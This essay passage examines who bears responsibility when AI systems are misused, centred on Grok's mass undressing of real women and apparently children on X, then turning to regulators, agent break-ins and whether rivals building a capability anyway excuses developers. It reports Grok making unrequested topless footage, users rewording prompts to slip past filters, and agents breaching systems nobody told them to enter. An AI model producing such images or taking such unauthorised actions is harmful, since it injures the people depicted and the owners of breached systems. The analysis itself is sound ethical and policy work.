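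People also speak of enabling harm when someone supplies a tool, as when a chemistry model suggests a poison that somebody else has to make. A social network that leaves a faked photograph online after a complaint allows harm. It is less clear whether a company causes, allows or enables harm when its own system fakes the photograph. If a clerk in a print shop pasted a neighbour's face onto a naked body at a customer's request, the shop would have made the picture, not merely enabled it. Replacing the clerk with a program might make a difference because the clerk sees the picture and can refuse, while nobody at a company sees most of what its program makes, but the company decided that nobody would look.

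### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is built into the social network X, where people can ask it questions and get answers in public. According to Futurism, Musk announced on 24 December 2025 that people could use Grok to edit images and videos on X. They didn't need the poster's permission. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* dates the one-click version to 29 December.

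In the last days of the year, many users began asking Grok to undress women and girls, often starting with a request for "a tiny bikini", Futurism reports. Some threads became steadily more pornographic. On 1 January, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and called it "Perfect", according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). He first commented on the controversy a day later, with a laughing emoji.

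An X user called DogeDesigner then defended Grok by comparing it to a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 3 January, X's safety team repeated the warning and listed penalties including permanent suspension and referral to the police. Belanger (2026) pointed out in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* that the team announced no change to Grok itself. New terms of service, in effect from 15 January, made users responsible for the AI content they created.

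xAI began restricting Grok's image tools within days. It limited image generation to paying customers on 9 January and announced restrictions on image editing for all users late on 14 January, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. One measure blocked Grok from making pictures of people in bikinis in places where they are illegal, CalMatters (2026) reported. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had announced temporary bans on Grok.

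Nobody has published a complete count of the images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, examined about 20,000 that Grok had generated between Christmas and New Year. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them, according to Lawfare, and 81 per cent of those people presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the 11 days from 29 December, then scaled up the results. Deepfake Watch reports the Center's estimates as about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites another analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 an hour.

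The figure for children is the least certain. The 23,000 in 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and the age of a person in a generated picture is often hard to judge. The Center also could not tell from the pictures who had consented. Some people were surely editing photographs of themselves, as Musk did, so 3 million is not the number of people Grok's users humiliated.

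The Center's estimate implies about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, well above the other estimate of 6,700, but the analysts measured different periods and may have defined "sexualised" differently. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't fully support that wording, because the number is an estimate and a sexualised picture of a child doesn't meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material everywhere. Still, even if the Center's estimate was ten times too high, there would have been about 2,300 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

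### Where the comparison with a pen fails

DogeDesigner's comparison depends partly on the idea that tools are value-neutral, but mainly on the idea that the user chose what to do. It is right about the user's responsibility. He picked the woman, found her photograph and asked Grok to undress her in it. His act was free, deliberate and informed, and he can't blame Grok for making it easy.

The order of events is a problem for the company. In Hart and Honoré's example, the stranger pours his petrol after the first man has finished with his cigarette. On X, the user made his request first, and then xAI's system drew the picture and X published it, so his choice didn't come between the company and the harm in the ordinary way. The company can answer that the user made the last human choice and the machines only carried it out. This is true, but people at xAI had already chosen how the machines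 would respond to such requests, and they could change the response at any time. Makers of pens and motors have no such control after the sale.

Salvaggio lists the points at which an AI company makes these choices. The company decides which pictures to train on. OpenAI, for example, removed pornography from the training data of its image generator DALL-E. The company can also have the system rewrite a user's request before generating a picture, and can run image recognition on the result and block it. Grok already detected that many of its own pictures were unsuitable for work and put a warning over them, so xAI could have blocked those pictures instead of only labelling them.

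The company also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. Grok's system prompt included an instruction that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage. This is literally correct, since "teenage" includes people of 18 and 19. Salvaggio suspects that the instruction may have made the model more likely to disregard warnings about children. He doesn't test this, but the instruction does suggest that somebody at xAI had thought about when Grok should treat a "girl" in a request as an adult.

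Belanger objects to the pen comparison for a different reason, which is that generators don't produce exactly what a user has in mind and may respond differently to the same request. This objection is weak when a man asks for a woman in a bikini and gets one, even if he didn't choose the colour. It is much stronger when the system goes beyond the request. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* reports that in August 2025, a reporter for The Verge selected Grok's "Spicy" setting for an innocuous video of Taylor Swift and got topless footage without asking for it. The reporter made no free and informed choice to undress anyone, so no such choice came between xAI and the video. The incident also gave the company four months' notice that its system would undress real women.

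Grok also differs from a pen, and from most other image generators, because X posted its pictures automatically, often in a thread where the woman pictured would see them. Most other generators show their results only to the person who asked, so someone who makes a faked nude at home still has to decide to share it. Ari Waldman, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*, says the pictures are not user-generated material because the company creates them, and that the user and the company can both be liable. Section 230, an American statute, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but lawyers still disagree about whether it applies to pictures made by a website's own AI.

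On Hart and Honoré's account, the user caused the harm in the ordinary cases, but that doesn't clear a company with a duty to guard against him. Gewirth's principle seems to clear the company, since the user knew what he was doing and intended it, but only in the broad wording that also clears the shopkeeper with the gun. Unlike Abrams, xAI could have prevented the harm without committing a serious wrong, and unlike King, it supplied the means of the attack. On Zimmerman's approach, the date matters. On 24 December the company should have expected some misuse but could perhaps say that it hadn't foreseen the scale. By 2 January the pictures were on its own public feed and its owner was commenting on them, so it had a much weaker excuse for every picture it made from then on.

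### Spicy mode and the price of a filter

Under the law on inducement, a company that encouraged its customers' choice has less room to blame them for it. Hart and Honoré treated persuading someone to do wrong as a separate basis of responsibility, even though the other person still decides freely. xAI marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, and sold the "spicy mode" that generates explicit content. In a lawsuit filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (reported in Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

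But a company can advertise erotic pictures of imaginary people, which adults may lawfully want, without encouraging anyone to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude. Musk's own posts are more awkward for the company. He shared an edited picture of Bill Gates in a bikini while users were making similar pictures of women who objected. That doesn't amount to asking people to abuse anyone, but a user who saw the owner joking about such pictures might reasonably conclude that the company didn't mind them.

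The light burden of prevention also counts against xAI. It restricted the feature for everyone about three weeks after announcing it, and lawful users lost little apart from the ability to put real people in revealing clothes. A company that could add a safeguard so soon after launch can't easily say that having one at launch was too burdensome. But Virginia says that people could still make non-consensual images through Grok's separate app and website after the January restrictions, and that users openly traded ways around them. Virginia takes this as evidence of bad faith, though it might also mean that blocking all such images is difficult. That would be a reason to forgive some failures, but not to forgive launching without trying to block the images.

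According to the Virginia complaint, most major developers had designed their products so that people couldn't make sexualised images, in order to avoid non-consensual ones. This is good evidence that a safeguard was practical and that customers would accept it. It doesn't prove negligence, because rivals may be too cautious. Courts consider what others in a trade do, but they decide for themselves what is reasonable, since a whole industry may be too careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

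Grok's safety team also appears to have been understaffed. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show it had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. If both figures are right, there were roughly 30 to 40 million users for each team member. A team that small couldn't have tested an image editor properly, even if its members were very good.

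### xAI's defence

xAI has a better case than DogeDesigner made for it. It says that it bans such material, removes users who make it and helps the police to catch them. In July 2026 it sued a user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. xAI accuses Harwood of "a calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool. It says that he opened accounts under false identities, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children, and kept rewording his requests until some got past Grok's filters.

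If that is accurate, Harwood fits the idea of an intervening agent much better than most of the people who used Grok that winter. He had to overcome a barrier that xAI had put in his way, and the company could argue that it tried to prevent the misuse and he deliberately got around its safeguard. No safeguard stops everyone, and a rule that blamed developers fully for every successful evasion would give them little credit for having safeguards. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who typed a few words under a woman's photograph and got what he wanted at the first attempt, because he had no barrier to overcome.

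Musk made the same argument on 14 January. He said that Grok refuses illegal requests, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes does something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs at once. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. He may have honestly reported what he knew, but his statement covered only naked images, and many of the complaints concerned children in bikinis or sexual poses. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) also refers to reports of photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

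In the Harwood complaint, quoted in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026), xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It says these had led to at least 244 arrests. This effort to catch offending users suggests that xAI did more than blame them.

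According to Deepfake Watch, plaintiffs in a class action against xAI say that one girl's stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a photograph taken when she was eleven. They say xAI sent a single report about him, attached only the innocent original, and then failed to answer when investigators asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have identified him. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the case resembles negligent entrustment, because xAI should have known from the thousands of images that he was using Grok for abuse.

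Enforcement also comes late for the person in the picture. X has long used software that matches uploads against known abuse images, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. Suspending or even imprisoning the user does not remove the picture from other people's phones. Musk's warning of 3 January was entirely about backward-looking responsibility, while most of the criticism was about the forward-looking kind, so he and his critics could both be right.

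xAI has also objected to how legislators define the wrong. In the summer of 2026 it sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification apps. Mike Masnick, who has little sympathy for Musk, agreed in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law had real problems and was not narrowly tailored, though the judge wanted to know why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. A company can fairly say that it should have a duty to prevent non-consensual images without accepting every law that claims to do so.

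### What the regulators are asking

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, has avoided the question of who really made the pictures. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, to update that assessment before making any significant change to the service, and to take proportionate steps to keep such content from users. Ofcom (2026) set out to establish whether X had done these things. Parliament has in effect put X in the position of the decorator, with an explicit duty to guard against what other people freely choose to do, so X could not excuse a failure in that duty by pointing to its users' choices.

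The duty applies to X as a place where users share content, and doesn't cover every chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom has warned that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots that make sexual deepfakes. So if someone makes the same picture in a separate app and never posts it on X, the app's maker may owe no such duty. This is odd if one thinks making the picture is more serious than sharing it.

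Ofcom had reached no finding when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October 2026. It had narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content and dropped, for the time being, the separate duties to protect children from harmful material. While gathering evidence, it had also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. That fault was unconnected with Grok, and X had corrected it. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

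The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle reported on 3 December 2026, the week the EU's separate ban on nudification tools took effect, that the case was still undecided. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it even if X regards Grok as a separate service. Otherwise a platform could escape the duty to foresee a risk by leaving the risky product out of its report.

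California has acted more directly against the maker. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of xAI in mid-January, and on 16 January he ordered the company to stop creating such images and to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. He gave it five days to confirm what it was doing. The order covers xAI both as the maker of the images and as a helper of the people who asked for them, so the state doesn't have to choose between those descriptions yet.

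The class action by women whom Grok's users depicted in sexual situations is also in California. A federal judge there refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A claim in the High Court in London will test whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection law, where liability depends on what a company told its customers. Oregon accuses the operators of X and Grok of promoting both products as safe (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, as well as the profits. If the states win on this ground, the judgment may do little to settle who is responsible for misuse, because the wrong would be the misleading promise.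 In a statement that Rankin quotes, the company replied that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Most people who used Grok that winter asked for a picture, got it, and had a fair idea of what would happen in between. An agent that works for hours, however, chooses its own steps towards a goal, and the user may not learn what they were until afterwards.

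A user who intends harm is still responsible for most of what the agent does. Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to get money out of a hospital, and the agent breaks in through a neighbouring clinic and wrecks the clinic's computers. The extortionist is responsible for that damage too, because he set out to do this kind of harm and left the details to the agent.

The case is different when the user means no harm. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out how a competitor keeps its prices so low, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. She gave the instruction freely, but she didn't choose a break-in and may not have known that the agent was capable of one. On Hart and Honoré's account, an uninformed choice doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility. If she had told the agent to use any means necessary, she might have been reckless, and then Gewirth's principle could relieve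 the developer. But many honest customers give careless instructions, and a company that sells agents to the public should expect that.

A developer can make the user responsible for more of what an agent does by having it ask permission before it enters any new system. If the shop owner reads a request to log in to her competitor's server and approves it, she is largely responsible for the break-in. This works less well by the two-hundredth request of the day, when she is approving them without reading them. Having to approve so many requests also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

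In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that under the federal hacking law the one "accessing" a computer is a person, not an AI agent, according to Techdirt. The difficult part is working out which person. The attack on Hugging Face involved no outside customer. Anthropic has likewise admitted that its models breached three companies during security tests. California sued in November after serving OpenAI with a subpoena in September, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

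If an AI agent decides to break into a system without being told to, its decision relieves the developer of responsibility only if the agent is a free and informed chooser who can answer for the choice. Nearly everyone in the dispute denies that machines are. An agent's unexpected step is then more like a breeze that spreads a fire than a stranger who pours petrol on it, and the developer remains responsible for the result. The developer could still avoid responsibility if the step were a freak coincidence, but OpenAI would find that hard to argue if its agents escaped its control as often as California says.

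## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

A developer that can't put all the responsibility on its users may argue that a competitor would build the same capability anyway. If a rival will soon release a model that finds security flaws just as well, refusing to build one won't protect hospitals from attack. Refusing may even make things worse, because a careful developer that drops out has no say in how such models are tested, who can buy them or whether defenders are warned. People use this argument from replaceability to defend both building a capability and releasing it, but it is a much stronger defense of building.

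### The chemist and his replacement

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a young chemist in poor health who can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will probably push the research harder.

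Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubts this is the right answer. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He calls the doctrine he opposes negative responsibility and, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), objects that it makes people responsible for too much.

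Williams thinks a utilitarian who dislikes the answer can't change it by appealing to remote effects, such as damage to George's conscience or the example he sets. If taking the job is best, guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing. George's decision is also too private to set a precedent, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. The point about privacy doesn't apply to a leading AI developer, because governments and rivals hear about it when such a company holds a model back.

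Jonathan Glover gave side effects more weight in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975). He starts with a scientist who says if he doesn't work on chemical weapons, somebody else will. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, because someone will always take the job. But he doesn't reject the excuse on principle. On his view, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises it, an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, and he asks how often an act really makes no difference.

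A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not do if they were turned away. If he refuses on moral grounds, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover considers a scientist who takes the job but plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. He warns that someone who constantly deceives people at work may find it hard to keep deception out of the rest of his life.

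These effects don't always decide the matter. Glover admits that a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might be right to take the job. A large AI company is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of influence and other products to sell.

Glover also discusses contributions that seem too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Kagan (2011) describes the wider puzzle, in which many people's acts together have bad results although no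 single act seems to change anything.

The university researcher who publishes a slightly better way to find flaws is in a similar position. If a hundred such papers together give intruders a usable tool, her contribution still counts, even though it was small. She has a better excuse if another group is about to publish the same method, since her paper then only makes the method available sooner.

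### Making a difference and wronging someone

Whether an act makes a difference and whether it wrongs anyone are separate questions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither changed whether the man died, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so bystanders are not included.

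Two developers that publish equally dangerous open-weight models in the same week resemble X and Y. An extortionist could have used either model, so neither developer can use the other's release as an excuse.

George's rival, however, hasn't acted yet. Parfit's principle is about people who all act, and it doesn't directly cover a case where one person acts and another only would have. But it would be strange to excuse a gunman because a second man stood behind him, ready to fire, and never did. The victim's complaint is against the man who shot him. Likewise, if a developer's model locks a hospital's records, the hospital can complain about that developer even if a rival's model would have done the same a month later.

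Replaceability can still affect what a developer ought to do. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked a man into drinking poison, and he will die painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the poisoned man loses nothing that matters and the other person is saved. A developer has a similar defence if an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation and its own release would help defenders. The defence is weaker if the developer only expects a rival to release such a model, because that model is not yet available to misuse.

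Someone might prefer not to take part in building something harmful, whatever happens as a result. Glover takes this idea from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave man can refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks they sometimes avoid doing wrong themselves in ways that leave other people worse off. If George's refusal led to deadlier weapons being built sooner, the victims would have little reason to be grateful for it. So a developer deciding whether to refuse has to ask what its refusal would lead to.

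### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in February 1939, while still in Poland, that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking that scientists had no business making such weapons and trying to put the idea out of his mind. But much of the research behind it was German, and he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on the bomb. He began experiments in Liverpool, and in early 1944 he went to Los Alamos to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

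His reasoning differed slightly from George's. Only one chemist can hold the post George is offered, but an Allied bomb would exist alongside a German one. Rotblat therefore also had to argue that the Allies could stop Hitler from using his bomb by threatening to retaliate. AI developers are usually in Rotblat's position, because a rival's model joins theirs on the market, so they too have to explain what good their additional model will do.

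Rotblat's reason also depended on a forecast about the Germans, and he kept checking it. At Los Alamos he saw how much effort the bomb required even from the Americans, whose resources the war had barely touched. He concluded that the Germans probably wouldn't manage it, but he stayed in case they had found a shortcut. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shocked him by saying over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

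Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed. In a 1985 essay, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat lists the explanations they gave him. Most often they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These were the scientists with a social conscience, and Rotblat thought most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. A company that starts building because it fears a careless rival may find it just as hard to stop if the rival drops out, since by then it will have investors and customers.

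The project tested its first bomb about seven months after Rotblat left, so his departure doesn't seem to have prevented anything. It also couldn't have had the side effects Glover describes, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. We therefore can't learn much from his case about what an open refusal might achieve. Rotblat also didn't claim to have learned his lesson for good, writing forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

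### What a two-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer has a model that can find flaws in widely used software. Once this model or an equally capable one is public, attackers do 10 units of harm a month until defenders fix the flaws. The fixes take three months from the day defenders learn of the danger. A rival will release an equally capable model in two months.

If the developer releases the model at once, attackers have three months and do 30 units of harm. If it instead withholds the model from the public but warns defenders and helps them find the flaws, defenders have a two-month head start when the rival's model appears. Attackers then have one month and do 10 units of harm. Withholding the model therefore prevents two-thirds of the harm, even though the rival was certain to release its own.

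| What the developer does | When the rival releases | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at once | After 2 months | 30 |
| Withholds and warns defenders | After 1 month | 20 |
| Withholds and warns defenders | After 2 months | 10 |
| Withholds and warns defenders | After 3 months or later | 0 |
| Withholds and tells nobody | After 2 months | 30 |
| Never builds the model | After 2 months | 30 |

The delay's net gain is less than the 20 units saved, because lawful users go without the model for two months. If they would have gained 4 units a month from it, they lose 8 and the net gain is 12. If they would have gained 10 units a month, they lose 20 and the net gain is zero.

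In this example, a shorter lead over the rival reduces the gain from withholding but doesn't turn it into a loss, so it isn't a reason to release. For leads of up to three months, each month of withholding prevents 10 units of harm and forgoes one month of benefits, so withholding is worthwhile for a one-month lead if it is worthwhile for a two-month lead. However, it might not be worthwhile for a week or two if it requires a fixed amount of work, such as vetting defenders and giving them access.

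Withholding the model without warning defenders achieves much less. Defenders start work only when the rival's model appears, so attackers still do 30 units of harm, but two months later. Never building the model has the same result, unless somebody can warn defenders convincingly without it. The argument from replaceability is right here, because the rival builds the model anyway and a developer that refuses to build can't tell anyone which flaws to repair.

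The argument that a careful developer should release first is partly right, but less so than its supporters suggest. Suppose safeguards cut the harm from the developer's own model to 6 units a month. If the developer releases its model at once and attackers switch to the rival's unprotected model after two months, the total harm over three months is 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 units. That is less harm than a careless release would cause, but more than twice the harm of withholding the model and warning defenders.

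All these figures hold only if the developer's choice doesn't affect the rival's release date. The warning may show the rival what is possible, or frighten it into hurrying. If the warning brings that date forward by a month, the harm rises from 10 units to 20. Building can also speed up a rival, which would weaken the case for building.

### How long a lead has lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the results of a test in which the company had its models attack flaws they had found in Firefox. The previous model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate"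 and treated that as a reason to give defenders an early start. Someone who argues that others would build it anyway might have treated the same forecast as a reason to release the model.

The forecast was right about other large companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Happe and colleagues describe its capabilities as comparable to Mythos Preview's. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on six security tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under a limit on how much text it could process, and completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

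Anthropic kept some of its lead on longer attacks. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where a model starts with access and has to work its way through. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of which model is stronger than of what either could do to a well-run bank.

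GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have built it in response. Both companies were already working toward the same capability, as the replaceability argument assumes. But OpenAI still controls access to its model, so the risk of misuse often depends less on when a rival company matches a capability than on when someone publishes an open-weight model that does.

Estimates of it run to several months:

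| Who estimated it | When | Open-weight lag | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months | General capability |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | General capability |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Computer security |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Computer security |

The July estimate is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It is based mainly on tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short security tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in computer security.

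*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, bases its October 2026 figure on the group's own index and a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Because the methods differ, the figures don't show that the lag has grown since July. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on general rankings to predict when someone will match a particular dangerous skill. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that in 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks than Anthropic's Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as a possible help with weapons of mass destruction. The Centre acknowledges that those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so the scores don't show that R1 could give as much help as Opus 4.

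If the usual lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight equivalents would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat April's unusually large jump. By late October, however, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This test differed from Anthropic's, so it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, but it shows that anyone could by then download a model that writes serious exploits.

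Followers' models are often cheaper too. AISI put the cost of a long run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which made less progress. A capability may therefore spread faster after someone copies it than when only its first developer sold it.

If defences take three months, as in the worked example, a lead of four to seven months would be enough to prevent all the harm. If they took a year, a six-month lead would prevent about half. In computer security, someone else usually has built the capability anyway, but the delay is long enough to be worth using to prepare defences.

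### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose two developers finish the same model on the same day, and no one else is close to finishing one. If both wait three months while defenders make repairs, attackers do no harm. If either releases at once, attackers do 30 units of harm. Each developer expects the other to release, decides that waiting would be pointless, and releases. Each prediction comes true only because the other developer made the same prediction and acted on it.

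Parfit's account fits this case well. Each developer made the outcome as good as it could, given what the other did, but they acted wrongly as a pair because together they could have made it better. Neither can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, though a developer with a fully independent rival could.

People often answer the excuse that someone else would do it anyway by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this test is less useful than it looks. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a full description of an act must include the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. With that fact included, the test gives the same answer as asking about the effects of one person's act. Without it, the test may imply that a country should disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. A developer whose only rival will release a capability regardless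 is in a similar position, so the test can't show that the developer should always refuse.

A developer has reason to find out whether its rival would also wait. If both mainly want to avoid harm, a credible assurance may be enough, because neither gains by releasing once it knows the other won't. If each would rather release first to win customers, each will be tempted to break a promise to wait, so they need a penalty or a law. Parfit suggests conditional promises, in which each party agrees to hold back only if all the others do. These require trust, and it is hard to get everyone in a large group to agree. A few leading companies might manage it, if competition law allows it, but they would still have to account for open-weight developers abroad who never joined.

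A developer's refusal may also change what its rivals do, even if they have no agreement. Glover calls this a spiral when each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way, and he warns that nobody can predict where one will start. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capabilities four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. That may have been a small spiral, or OpenAI may have decided independently.

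A developer's forecast about its rivals also deserves some suspicion when the developer profits from believing it. The excuse that someone else would build it anyway is strongest when an equal capability is already public, because the claim can then be checked. It is weaker when a rival is months away, since defenders can use those months to prepare. And if the rival is building only because it expects the developer to build, the developer is partly responsible for the rival's decision.

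## Do restrictions prevent more harm than they cost?

Even a developer with a long lead over its rivals would be wrong to withhold a capability if doing so would cause lawful users to lose more than potential victims would gain. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a way to compare the two. It divides misuse into a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond.

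People can intervene at any stage of misuse. To reduce the harm from faked nudes, a developer can stop its image generator from making them, a social network can find and remove them, and a court can punish whoever asked for them. The restriction may not involve AI at all. Someone who has used a model to design a poison still needs ingredients, and governments already control many of those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

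Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, because people know more by then. A social network can see what a picture shows and where somebody posted it, whereas a developer that removes a skill from its model affects everyone who would have used it. They think restricting a capability is warranted under three conditions:

1. Measures later in the chain don't work well enough. It is very hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, so governments try to stop others from getting one.
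2. The harm from misuse is large. It may outweigh the benefits, as with an app that only undresses people in photographs, or it may be severe in absolute terms, as with new poisons.
3. The restriction can be targeted, so that it reduces misuse with little effect on legitimate use. A developer might limit access only for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, for example.

The paper's abstract joins these conditions with "and". In a later summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The difference matters for an agent that finds security flaws. Its misuse can be grave and hard to defend against, but any restriction also affects many defenders. The looser version seems better, since a large enough harm can justify a restriction that also affects legitimate users.

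### Scoring a filter

Anderljung and Hazell also give a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A restriction's score is its Value Ratio multiplied by its Targetedness Ratio:

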